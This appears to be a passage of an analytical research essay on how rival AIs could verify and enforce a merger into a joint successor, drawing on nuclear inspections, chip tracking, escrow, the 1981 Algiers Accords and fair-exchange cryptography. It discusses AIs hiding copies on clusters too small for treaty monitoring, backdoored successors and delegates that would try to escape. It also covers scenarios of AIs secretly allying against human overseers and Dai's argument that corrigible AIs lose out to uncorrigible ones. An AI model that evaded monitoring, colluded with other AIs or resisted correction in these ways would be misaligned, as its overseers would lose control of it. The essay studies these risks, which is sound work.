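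The best-tested precedent for checking that a declaration is complete comes from South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons and had made the uranium core for a seventh when it ended the program in 1989. It dismantled the weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and declared its highly enriched uranium, the weapons' core material. It didn't say what the uranium had been for, and the treaty didn't require it to. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete.

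Six months before South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons, IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that the lists of nuclear sites and materials were incomplete. Its calculations for two enrichment plants didn't quite balance, however. Inspectors had also visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests. The agency's next report, IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), describes two shafts that South Africa had dug at the same site for underground tests.

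The inspectors may have been closer to the truth than the first report suggests. In the PNNL interviews, one said that if South Africa hadn't confessed, the agency would have had to raise the matter itself, because the country had far more enriched uranium than its research reactor needed.

The inspectors checked whether South Africa's declaration was complete by working out how much uranium could exist. An enrichment plant can produce only so much from a given amount of raw uranium in a given time, so they estimated the plant's output from its operating records and compared it with what South Africa had declared. This was possible only because the records covered 15 years, when the rules required countries to keep them for just five. The FBI and agencies from other countries tested samples of the records and confirmed their dates. The inspectors then reconstructed the plant's history with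 hand calculators. One said he never doubted the records because he came to recognize the habits of the people who had written them and didn't think anyone could fake that, though a very capable AI probably could.

The 1993 report concluded that South Africa had declared about as much highly enriched uranium as the plant could have made, and that everything supplied to the weapons program had come back. But South Africa had finished destroying most of the program's secret documents the day before the announcement. It had no records of how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices, and its records of the dismantling were short handwritten lists.

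The inspectors later burned the remaining weapons records in the desert so that nobody could use them to rebuild the bombs. One inspector admitted that they had no way of knowing whether copies existed. The successor would have the same problem if it tried to establish whether any copies of A remained.

Kelley, the team's weapons engineer, credits much of the success to cooperation. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked, though it wouldn't discuss its foreign suppliers or its weapon delivery systems. The agency still took until 2010 to conclude formally that all of the country's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use. One of Kelley's main lessons is not to destroy evidence before inspectors have analyzed it thoroughly. For merging AIs, this means the parents shouldn't wipe their old machines as soon as they shut down.

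A member of the British Parliament still wanted the IAEA to investigate whether South Africa had hidden finished warheads (Hansard, 1995). The government replied that the agency had already confirmed the country's status, and said it had no plans to ask again.

South Africa also wanted the world to believe it and was still there to answer questions years later, whereas a merging parent might want to deceive its rival and won't be around afterward. The inspectors' method wouldn't find copies of A either, because A can copy itself any number of times using almost no resources, while making more enriched uranium takes raw uranium and time in a plant.

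### Looking for undeclared computers

A copy of an AI needs chips to run on, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so researchers can estimate how many exist. The research organization Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use these figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

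Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Smaller sites are harder to recognize. The table gives the size of sites in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The last column gives the deadlines in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

| H100-equivalents at the site | What an outsider could notice | Deadline for monitoring sites above this size |
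|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A 10-megawatt power supply, and cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Day 10 |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since everything fits in a 12-meter container | Day 100 |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did try, investigators couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The figure of 10,000 rests on one open study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better.

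Notes on a draft treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give similar estimates. Clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find, clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy, clusters of 1,000 are uncertain, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be difficult. According to the notes, it would be hard to rule out a secret project by a state that sabotaged the search on its own territory, and B would face the same difficulty with A.

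Investigators could also trace the spending. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. Spreading the work over many small sites would make each one less visible, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* notes that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might report what they saw. A would face less of this risk if it could use robots or copies of itself, which would have no reason to inform on it.

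Evidence from smuggling suggests that sales records miss many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite US export controls. In a recent scenario, the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Even that would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips unaccounted for.

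Power use may also become a weaker clue to hidden computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce, so a state might generate that much in secret. The amount of work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would need about a tenth of the power after five years.

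These proposals mostly aim to stop anyone from training a powerful new AI, which takes far more computing than running an existing one. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because such a cluster would need two years for the smallest training run they want to ban. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. A copy of A might therefore run on a cluster too small to be monitored under the treaty. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which studies how to detect an AI that has escaped human control, assumes that such an AI would need infrastructure that outsiders can observe, but acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong.

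Unlike treaty inspectors, the successor could replace the world's chips with ones that run only its own software, as the fictional Consensus-1 does. It would then need to find only the remaining old chips that could run a copy of A, rather than every drive that might hold one. Those chips would gradually wear out, and A's copy couldn't easily make more.

### Whether the successor keeps its goals

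Even if neither parent hid anything, the successor will probably redesign itself, because a more capable version could do more for its goals. If it judges each change by its present goals, it has a reason to keep those goals. For example, a successor that gives A's utility a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4 could change the weights to 1 and 0. It would then do more for A and less for B, but by its present weights the loss to B would be at least as large as the gain to A, so it has no reason to make the change.

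This argument covers only changes that the successor makes deliberately and understands. If each redesign had a 0.1% chance of damaging the successor's goals without it noticing, the chance of damage after 1,000 redesigns would be 63%. A successor with a readable specification of its goals could check every new version against that specification. One that learned its goals in training might have nothing reliable to check against, and further training could shift its goals without anyone deciding to change them.

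Proofs are of limited help here. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. A successor that required proof that its replacement reasoned soundly might therefore reject any replacement that used the same proof system, and accept only one that used a weaker system. To avoid this, it could prove narrower claims, such as that the new version uses the same weights, or accept strong evidence instead of proof. Either approach would leave some risk, and neither parent would be there to judge whether that risk was acceptable.

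### Cases that nobody foresaw

A successor that keeps its goals perfectly could also face a question that those goals don't answer. Suppose the parents agreed to use 60% of the accessible universe for paperclips and 40% for staples, and defined "accessible" as everything within a certain distance. The successor later finds a way to travel much farther. With complete utility functions, it could work out what to do from how much each parent valued the new region. But if the parents wrote only a rule for dividing the old region, their agreement doesn't cover the new one.

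Treaties between countries deal with such cases by letting the parties change the text. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a council initially made up of the United States and China could amend the agreement by consensus and would hold a review every three years. A technical body could update definitions more quickly unless the council vetoed the change. Each country would still exist to protect its interests and could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but merged AIs can't revise their agreement, protect their interests or withdraw.

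The parents could tell the successor to do whatever they would have agreed to. It could apply the Nash bargaining solution to the new region, for example, using their recorded preferences and the balance of power before the merger. The result would depend on how well the successor understood the parents, and nobody could correct it if it misunderstood them.

Each parent could instead leave behind a sealed delegate with no resources of its own, which the successor would have to consult. But these delegates would be surviving copies, or nearly so, and each would have a reason to try to escape. If both had to approve every decision, B's delegate could also block any use of the new region until staples got half of it. The parents could limit this with a default rule, such as keeping the old 60/40 split until both delegates agreed to change it. A's delegate would then have no reason to accept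 less than 60% for paperclips.

Grossman and Hart described ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. After a complete merger, the successor owns everything, so it makes these decisions. The parents can influence those decisions only through the goals and instructions they gave the successor before shutting down.

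## How escrow in human deals compares

Human deals often involve a less extreme version of the parents' problem, because one side has to hand over something valuable before it can be sure the other will keep its word. An escrow agent, a court or a government usually makes this safe. Two dominant AIs would have no such outsider, so the successor would also have to make the handover safe.

### A deposit in a company sale

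Suppose a buyer pays $100 million for a private company. The seller has made formal statements about it, called representations, such as that it has paid its taxes and that nobody is suing it. The buyer has looked into these but can't be certain. A typical escrow works like this:

1. When the company changes hands, the buyer pays the seller $90 million and sends $10 million to an escrow agent, often a bank.
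2. The agent holds and invests the money under written instructions that both sides have signed.
3. If the buyer finds that a representation was false, it sends a claim for a stated amount.
4. The seller has a fixed time to object, which is 20 business days in a contract quoted in Law Insider's *Disposition and Termination of the Escrow Funds Clause Samples*. If it doesn't object, the agent pays the claim.
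5. If the seller does object, the agent keeps the disputed money until both sides send a joint instruction or a court or arbitrator makes a final ruling.
6. On the release date, the agent sends the seller everything that the buyer hasn't claimed.

An escrow agent follows instructions and doesn't judge disputes, a role Thomson Reuters calls "ministerial". Under a contract in Law Insider's *The Escrow Fee Sample Clauses*, an agent that receives conflicting instructions can keep holding the money. It must obey a court order, and it isn't liable if another court later reverses that order.

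A buyer could abuse an escrow by refusing to sign the release, but the seller can then sue. In a case described in *Chancery Addresses Indemnification and Escrow Provisions in Merger Agreement* (2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery let sellers seek an order forcing the buyer to sign. It read their agreement as requiring the escrow agent to hold money back only for claims that named a specific amount. The agent can be simple and passive because a court can resolve such disputes.

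The newest figures come from a study by SRS Acquiom, a company that provides services for such deals. According to Wallen (2026), in *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study*, it covers more than 2,300 acquisitions, worth $569 billion, that closed between 2020 and 2025. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) gives these amounts for 2025, as shares of the deal's value:

| | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
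| All escrows, uninsured deals | 11.1% | 14.7% |
| All escrows, insured deals | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Escrows for false representations, uninsured deals | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Escrows for false representations, insured deals | 0.5% | 2.2% |

About 46% of the deals had insurance that pays the buyer if the seller's representations turn out to be false. This insurance largely replaces the deposit.

The agent usually holds the deposit for about a year. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026) found a median of 12 months in uninsured deals, while the buyer could make most claims for a median of 15 months. In a deal that matched both medians, the buyer would have no deposit to cover claims made in the last three months.

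Many deals have a second, smaller escrow to cover corrections to the price, which depends on figures that accountants can't settle until after the sale. This escrow is typically about 1% of the price, according to SRS Acquiom's *SRSA 2025 Deal Terms Study*. Wallen, in *Deal Terms for M&A Escrows*, reports that 93% of deals allow for a correction and that 89% of those end up needing one.

The escrow covers errors in the estimated price and, up to the size of the deposit, false statements that the buyer discovers in time. For larger losses or frauds that surface later, the buyer has to rely on insurance or a lawsuit, if the contract allows one. The escrow doesn't protect a buyer who simply paid too much. It also doesn't protect against a party backing out before the sale, because usually nobody deposits anything until then.

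Software customers use escrow to protect themselves in case a supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining a program they depend on. A hospital's supplier, for example, can deposit the source code with an agent, who gives it to the hospital if either happens. This also makes it harder for the supplier to exploit a customer that can't easily switch. An outdated or incomplete deposit would be useless, so some customers pay the agent to build the program from the deposited code and compare it with the one they use. This test is closer to what the parent AIs need than checking a date or a signature. But a match shows only that the hospital has the right code, which could still contain a backdoor.

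### Money for hostages in 1981

Escrow has also worked between enemies. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets. In January 1981, Iran still held 52 Americans. Iran risked the United States keeping the assets if it released the hostages first, while the United States risked Iran keeping the hostages if it returned the assets first.

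Algeria acted as intermediary and set out the solution in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the main document of what became known as the Algiers Accords. Four kinds of bank took part:

- Overseas branches of US banks held many of the frozen deposits and had to give them up.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, acting for the US government, collected those deposits and added the Iranian gold and securities that it held itself.
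- The Bank of England stored everything. Time thought that Iran was likely to trust it because it had loudly protested the freeze.
- Algeria's central bank was the escrow agent. The account was in its name, and it told the Bank of England when to pay.

The exchange then went in this order:

1. The assets went into the Federal Reserve's own account at the Bank of England and from there into the escrow account, as Carter (1981), in *United States-Iran Agreement on Release of the American Hostages*, explained to Congress.
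2. Algeria's central bank confirmed that the escrow account held $7.955 billion, including 1.6 million ounces of gold valued at $940 million.
3. Iran let the hostages leave.
4. Algeria's government certified that they had left safely.
5. The Bank of England paid out on the Algerian central bank's instructions.

Of the $7.955 billion, $3.667 billion went back to the Federal Reserve to repay Iran's loans from groups of banks that included American ones. Another $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputed amounts. Iran received the remaining $2.87 billion, a little over a third of the total.

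Either country could withdraw on 72 hours' notice before Algeria certified the hostages' departure. If Iran withdrew, the assets went back to the United States. If the United States withdrew, it got them back only after the 72 hours had passed without Algeria certifying the departure. The United States therefore couldn't wait until the hostages were on their way and then cancel the payment.

On January 19, 1981, Carter said the United States would release the money after the hostages were free, while Iran's negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, said Iran would release the hostages after the money arrived. *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a Congressional Research Service chronology compiled from news reports, records both statements. Both could be true because escrow splits a payment into a deposit and a release, and the hostages could leave after the first and before the second.

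The deal still almost stalled. The Bank of England was missing a document from Iran's central bank, and Nabavi objected to an 11-page appendix that he thought would make Iran give up some of its claims. Algerian diplomats reportedly persuaded the Iranians that the appendix was harmless. Algeria announced at 7 a.m. Washington time on January 20 that the money was in place. Iran had promised to act "immediately", but nobody could force it to, and the hostages' plane took off more than five hours after the announcement, just after Carter left office.

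The escrow also covered only part of the bargain. Iran had about $2.2 billion in banks inside the United States, according to press reports at the time, and the United States had six months to transfer that money. Nothing in escrow secured the American pledge to stay out of Iran's internal affairs. The day after the hostages left, the new Reagan administration began reviewing the agreements, and a rumor spread that it might cancel them. A White House spokesman said this was unlikely because international law and custom bound the United States. Iran had already given up the hostages, so it had to rely on that law and custom.

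The countries created a nine-member tribunal for later disputes. Each country chose three members, and those six chose the other three. Iran also had to keep at least $500 million in a separate account to pay successful American claims. The account started at $1 billion.

The bank loans came to less than the $3.667 billion set aside to repay them, and the accords didn't say who should get the difference. By March 1986, about $485 million remained in the account. The United States wanted to negotiate a new agreement, but the Iran-US Claims Tribunal found in *A15 doc 802-T-Award (20 August 1986)* (1986) that the general US promise to restore Iran's finances already covered the money. Merging AIs could easily leave a similar gap in their agreement and have no tribunal to fill it.

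### Two companies that become a third

Escrow agents give the assets back or pass them on, whereas a joint successor keeps them. The closest human equivalent is a corporate consolidation, in which two companies combine to form a new one. In an ordinary merger, one of the original companies survives.

Section 251 of Delaware's corporate law, *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, sets out the procedure for a consolidation. Each company's board approves an agreement that must include the new company's charter. Each company's shareholders then get at least 20 days' notice of a vote, and a majority of the shares entitled to vote must approve. The companies then file the agreement, or a certificate summarizing it, with Delaware's secretary of state. The consolidation takes effect on filing or at a later time stated in the document.

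Under Section 259, both old companies cease to exist as separate entities at that moment, and the new company owns all their property. It also takes on their debts, and creditors can collect from it as if it had borrowed the money itself. Neither company has to go first, because the law transfers everything at once. If the agreement allows it, either board can call off the deal until the merger takes effect.

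The law also covers hidden reserves, at least in principle, because it transfers "all property", listed or not. If one company forgot about a warehouse or concealed it, the new company still owns it and could call the police on an executive who kept the keys. But an AI that leaves a data center off its list still controls it.

Nothing physical changes at the moment companies consolidate. The transfer works because banks, land registries, courts and police all treat the new company as the owner from then on, and they are strong enough to make everyone else do so. The state therefore makes the transfer happen at a single moment, which rival AIs would have to achieve by physical means.

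When a human company disappears in a merger, its shareholders also remain and can object. Some of those who didn't vote for the deal can ask the Court of Chancery to set a fair cash price for their shares, excluding any value that comes from the merger itself, though the law often denies this right to shareholders of publicly traded companies. The merger agreement can also appoint a representative to enforce the shareholders' rights after their company is gone. When a parent AI is gone, no one remains to do this for it unless it left a delegate behind.

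### Who holds, checks and enforces

| | Company-sale escrow | Algiers Accords | Delaware consolidation | Joint successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the assets before completion? | The escrow agent | The Bank of England | Each company keeps its own | The successor, as they arrive |
| Who checks the conditions? | Buyer and seller, or a court if they disagree | Algeria | Boards and shareholders, before the state accepts the filing | The successor, by rules that the parents wrote |
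| What happens on failure? | The agent holds the money until the dispute ends | The assets return to the United States | The companies stay separate, and one may owe a penalty | The successor acts for the parent that transferred, or returns the assets |
| Who enforces? | Courts | Algeria and the banks for the exchange, a tribunal for later claims | The state | The successor |
| Can anyone undo it? | A court can order repayment | Either country can withdraw until Algeria certifies the departure | A board may be able to withdraw until it takes effect | The parents can withdraw until the transfers are complete |

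The successor in the last column is unusual because it holds the assets, enforces the agreement and ends up owning everything. Human deals tend to separate these roles. An escrow agent earns a fee and has no stake in who gets the money. At the Bank of England, the holder didn't even decide when to pay.

The successor does have an interest in the outcome if it already has the agreed goals. Suppose A has transferred everything and B has transferred all but 5% of its missiles. Finishing the merger probably serves the combined goals much better than returning everything and risking a war. The successor would therefore have a reason to overlook the missing missiles, and B could count on this when deciding how many to keep. The parents could avoid this by copying the 1981 arrangement. A small program with no goals beyond its instructions would check the transfers, and the successor would adopt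 the agreed goals only when that program signaled it to.

An escrow agent in a human deal also doesn't need to be strong. The Bank of England could safely hold almost $8 billion because neither the United States nor Iran was going to attack Britain to get it. Rival AIs might find a weaker agent they both considered honest, but its honesty wouldn't stop either of them from seizing the deposit. The successor therefore has to use the deposited assets to protect the deposit.

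### What a deposit could do for rival AIs

Deposits could help with hold-up. In the earlier example, once A had spent 60 on a successor worth 100, B could cut A's share from 80 to 50. An unconditional advance of 30 didn't help, but escrow makes the payment conditional. Suppose B deposits 30, and the escrow agent pays it to A if B walks out after A has done its work. A breakdown now leaves A 30 better off and B 30 worse off than without the deposit. If the parents split the 100 equally from that starting point, A gets 80 and B gets 20, as they first agreed.

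Delaware law similarly lets a merger agreement penalize a company that fails to complete the deal. Under section 261, the penalty can include the premium that the other company's shareholders would have received. A court can decide which company was at fault. Without a court, A could do poor work, drive B away and then claim the deposit.

The parents could avoid this by building a small vault together and programming it to destroy the deposit if the merger fails for any reason. Nobody would then have to decide who was at fault, and A would gain nothing from a breakdown. B would have to deposit 60 instead of 30 to restore the original terms. B should add to the deposit only as A spends, because depositing too early would let A hold up B. The deposit would have the same effect on the bargaining as matching A's spending, except that B would get its 60 back if the merger succeeds. The vault would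 need to destroy the deposit faster than either parent could break in, which is easier if the deposit consists of secret keys rather than factories.

Against defection, a deposit has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. In the audit example, A got 3 from an honest merger, 1 if B caught it cheating and walked away, and 20 from a successful backdoor. Suppose A also forfeits a deposit D when B catches it. If the audit catches a backdoor with probability c, A is better off being honest when

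D > (17 − 19c) / c.

| Chance that the audit catches a backdoor | Deposit needed to deter A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 151 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 80% | 2.25 |
| 90% | None |

A deposit of 15 is already five times what A gets from the honest merger, and A can't deposit more than it owns. When a company is sold, an escrow of about 10% of the price is enough because a seller who lies usually gains only a somewhat better price, and because the buyer may still be able to sue. A parent with a working backdoor, by contrast, could gain everything its rival had.

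The buyer of a company can spend a year running the business and looking for problems while the escrow agent holds the deposit. After AIs merge, only the successor can look for problems. If it finds a hidden data center, it can reduce A's weight, which is much like paying out part of a deposit. That remedy wouldn't work for a backdoor in the successor, because the backdoor could stop the successor from looking for it.

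Escrow helps even less with verification. Escrow agents do best with conditions that are easy to observe, such as a date, a signature or a court order. Algeria had to check more than most, sending six doctors to examine the hostages before they left and making sure that all 52 were out of Iran. That was still much easier than determining a neural network's goals. An escrow agent that could check the successor's goals would help the parents a great deal, but only because it had some other way to solve the verification problem.

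### Exchanges that use the third party less

Cryptographers have tried to reduce the third party's role, since they can't remove it entirely from a fair exchange. In the late 1990s, N. Asokan and co-authors developed optimistic fair exchange, in which the third party does nothing unless something goes wrong. Suppose Alice and Bob want to exchange signatures on a contract:

1. Alice encrypts her signature so that only the third party can open it. She sends it to Bob with a proof that the right signature is inside.
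2. Bob checks the proof and sends Alice his signature.
3. Alice sends Bob her signature unencrypted.

If Alice skips the last step, Bob gives the third party his own signature and Alice's encrypted one. The third party decrypts Alice's signature for Bob and saves Bob's for Alice. If Bob never replies to the first message, Alice can ask the third party to cancel the exchange. Honest people will rarely need the third party's help, so one third party can serve many of them.

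The method depends on what the third party can do when someone cheats. Asokan and co-authors distinguished items the third party can produce itself, such as a signature it can decrypt, from items it can cancel, such as some bank payments. A missile fits neither category, because if B keeps a missile it owes, the third party can't decrypt a replacement, and canceling B's ownership has no effect while B's soldiers guard the silo.

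Atomic swaps seem to do without a third party altogether. They let people trade cryptocurrencies that exist on separate ledgers, which are shared records of who owns which coins. A developer known as TierNolan described the basic method on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. In a typical version:

1. Alice chooses a secret number and gives Bob its hash, from which he can't work out the number.
2. Alice locks her coins on the first ledger. Anyone who can unlock them needs both Bob's key and the secret, and if nobody does so within 48 hours, Alice can take them back.
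3. Bob locks his coins on the second ledger in the same way for Alice, but with a limit of 24 hours.
4. Alice takes Bob's coins, which forces her to publish the secret.
5. Bob uses the published secret to take Alice's coins.

If Alice never publishes the secret, both get their coins back. The different time limits protect Bob, because even if Alice waits until the last minute, he has about a day to collect. He can still lose everything if he is offline for that day. Alice also gets a small advantage, since she can watch prices for most of the first day and complete the trade only if it still suits her.

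The two ledgers act as the third party in the swap, though no person or company holds the coins. Thousands of computers keep each ledger and follow its rules whatever Alice and Bob want. If A and B were the only ones keeping a ledger, each could reject any entry it disliked, and no majority could overrule it.

Ledgers also work because owning a coin just means being recorded as its owner. Delaware can transfer a factory by changing a record too, but only because the state can remove anyone who ignores the change. Nobody can do that to either of two dominant AIs, so recording the successor as the owner of B's factory doesn't give it control of the factory.

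The parents could make some of their physical assets more like digital ones. If A's chips ran only programs signed with a certain key, A could transfer much of their value instantly by handing over the key. But A would still have the chips in its buildings and could try to replace the mechanism that checks signatures. The parents could use these methods more safely for the secrets and signatures they exchange during construction, with a small jointly built machine as the third party.

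### Holding payments to AIs in escrow

Redwood Research's 2025 proposal *Making deals with early schemers* would use escrow for deals between humans and AIs. It considers an AI that secretly has goals its developer didn't intend but is too weak to have a real chance of taking over. The developer would offer to pay the AI for helping to make later AIs safe, for example by admitting to its hidden goals, no longer sabotaging research or pointing out security flaws.

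AIs can't own property or enforce contracts in court, so the payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money and hold it until society was stable and people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then have the trustees spend the money on almost anything harmless, such as a cause it favored or computing time to reflect on its values.

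Merging AIs have to finish checking before they shut down. In an escrow deal, the developer can wait to check, perhaps for many years, because the money is still in escrow and humans are still in charge. The AI has a reason to keep cooperating in the meantime because it gets paid only if humans stay in control.

The AI takes most of the risk. It may reveal its secrets during the negotiation and then forget it happened, while the developer remembers everything. It also can't easily tell whether the foundation exists, because developers sometimes train AIs on invented facts and the foundation could be one of them. A merging parent can at least watch its rival build the successor. Redwood Research suggests making the offer more credible by openly setting up the money and legal structure beforehand, and by keeping smaller promises to AIs now.

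The legal system would bind the trustees only imperfectly, because nobody designed it for AI clients. But it still gives the AI an institution stronger than the trustees, which a merging parent lacks. The proposal is also explicitly for AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. A much more powerful AI might ignore the offer and try to take over, or demand a large share of the future in return.

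## Why rivals might choose another arrangement

A full merger takes a lot of resources, and the parents can't undo it. Rivals that mainly want to stop fighting could instead divide what they own and stay separate, or read each other's code. They could also build an agent that only enforces a treaty, or depend on each other so heavily that either would lose too much by breaking away.

| Arrangement | What each side must verify | What the sides can reverse | When it makes most sense |
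|---|---|---|---|
| Joint successor | The successor's goals and hardware, and that the rival kept nothing back | Nothing after the handover | When one thorough check costs less than years of watching a rival |
| Dividing resources | Where the border is, and that the rival isn't preparing to cross it | Everything, and either side can act alone | When both can pursue their goals side by side and the balance of power is steady |
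| Reading each other's code | That the code controls all of the rival's resources, after every change | Everything, since each keeps its resources | When the programs are short, readable and rarely change |
| Treaty with a limited enforcement agent | The agent's rules and hardware, and whether the rival obeys the treaty | The terms, if both agree | When the terms cover things that inspectors can see and count |
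| Mutual dependence | That the rival still can't manage alone | Everything | When the alliance only has to last a short time |

### Keeping the peace without a successor

A division of resources can hold without enforcement if it doesn't upset the balance of power. In Dai's example, country A expects $17 trillion and country B expects $1 trillion from a war over B's $20 trillion territory. If B instead gives A land worth $18 trillion, it keeps its army and the other $2 trillion. Assuming a new war would put all the land at stake again, both sides have something to lose, unlike the loser of the die roll, and neither gains by attacking because each already has more than it expects from war.

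But land can include factories and military bases. If the new land raised A's chance of winning from 0.9 to more than 0.95, A would expect more than 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18 from a war, so it would attack. Division also fails when goals are all-or-nothing, because an AI that needs 60% of the universe for paperclips gets no value from half of it.

AIs that read each other's code could in theory enforce the same agreements as a merger, but reading code has worked poorly even with small programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analyzing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Duclaux and colleagues call full access to an opponent's program a strong assumption. An AI may only be able to question its rival, or may know little more than which company made it.

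B would also have to keep reading A's code, because A could rewrite itself after an inspection. But a mistake can do B much less harm than in a merger. If B misreads A's code in a deal over one mine, for example, it loses only that mine.

Under a treaty, the parents survive and build an agent with a narrow job, such as counting the chips in each data center and defending whichever parent is attacked. If A and B are equally strong, even a small force gives the defender the advantage. If A is twice as strong as B, the agent needs more than a quarter of A's resources to do this. The same is true in a gradual handover, but under a treaty the parents can stop transferring resources at that point. They can also correct a mistake in the rules later if they design the agent to accept changes that both approve.

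*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race between two states or blocs and proposes comparing treaties by how much the first side to defect increases its chance of winning. The treaty with the smallest increase is the most stable. A treaty based on verification might be easy to abandon suddenly, but the first defector may gain less from doing so, plausibly because the other side can restart its own work just as quickly.

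Rivals might choose mutual dependence because it requires them to build the least. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and secretly allies with Deep-1, the AI that later becomes Deep-2. They mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs throughout the work of the Chinese company that runs Deep-1. Each would do best to cooperate until it could seize power alone, then defect, but neither gets the chance.

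Suppose two such allies, A and B, each get 50 from the alliance and would get 30 by leaving, so both stay. If A learns to do B's share of the work and could then get 60 alone, it leaves. Each ally therefore has a reason to secretly learn the other's job. In the scenario, Agent-4 and its partner stay together from October to December because they depend on each other. They then need a firmer arrangement with the American AI, Elara-3, which could soon become powerful enough to defeat them both.

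### Dai's case for merging anyway

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by merging. The ability to coordinate would then be an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so AIs that could merge would tend to beat those that couldn't, whatever either preferred.

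Many researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that humans can correct them or shut them down, along with any successors they build. Dai drew the uncomfortable corollary for AI safety that a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. Suppose A is corrigible and B isn't. If their joint successor obeys A's human overseers, those humans could one day delete B's goals from it. If it doesn't obey them, A has helped to build something that its overseers can't control.

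Corrigible AIs may sometimes be able to merge. In the paperclip example, B has a 0.36 chance of reaching its goal by merging and a 0.27 chance by fighting, so it would accept a corrigible successor if it put the chance of humans removing its goals below one in four. Humans could also approve a successor that they can't correct. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 reports its secret negotiations to the White House, which decides to go ahead with the deal. But approval takes time and may never come, so an AI that doesn't need approval still has an advantage. Developers who keep their AIs corrigible could lose out to developers who don't.

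A critic of Dai's argument pointed out that cooperation doesn't always win. In nature, an organism can do well by benefiting from others' cooperation and contributing nothing. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to make it mutual, which a merger would provide. That deals with free riders inside the merger, but not with rivals outside it, such as a third AI that could grow while A and B spend a year replacing their chips.

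How much the AIs gain by merging also depends on what they would do otherwise. If A and B can already avoid a war by dividing land, a merger can add only smaller gains, such as lower spending on defense. Nobody has estimated how large those gains would be for AIs, or whether they would make up for the resources spent building a successor.

### Whether AIs will coordinate that well

Another critic argues that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree, and that current AIs can't merge. If the ability grows gradually, power should concentrate gradually too, and people would have time to notice and pull back. The critic expects humans to hand over control to AIs only modestly better at coordinating than people are. AIs with different goals would still use laws and trade, because even the powerful usually lose less that way than by going to war.

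One reply is that AIs can still end up acting as a single agent if progress is gradual. This doesn't really contradict the critic, who is mainly concerned with the period when humans are still in charge. Gradual progress would probably make the simpler arrangements possible first. AIs that already had a working treaty would gain less from merging, though they might use the treaty to prepare for a merger.

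AIs also might not understand each other well enough to coordinate. One skeptic compared AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Testing a copy of a rival may not help much, because AIs would find it as hard as humans do to contain a capable AI safely. Someone answered that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the benefits of coordination and overcome such obstacles. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since the AI being read would be more intelligent too. Jointly building a successor avoids some of this difficulty, but much less if the successor learns its goals.

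In a 2025 response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen argued that the merger in that scenario is implausible, partly because the two AIs are so unequal. The American AI, Agent-5, is months ahead of its Chinese rival, which could make it vastly more intelligent. The weaker AI couldn't tell an honest successor from a rigged one. Gatlen compared this to the lemons problem in economics, in which buyers who can't recognize a bad used car won't pay full price for a good one. The weaker AI would want better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than Agent-5 would offer. Negotiating would also take time, during which human overseers might become suspicious.

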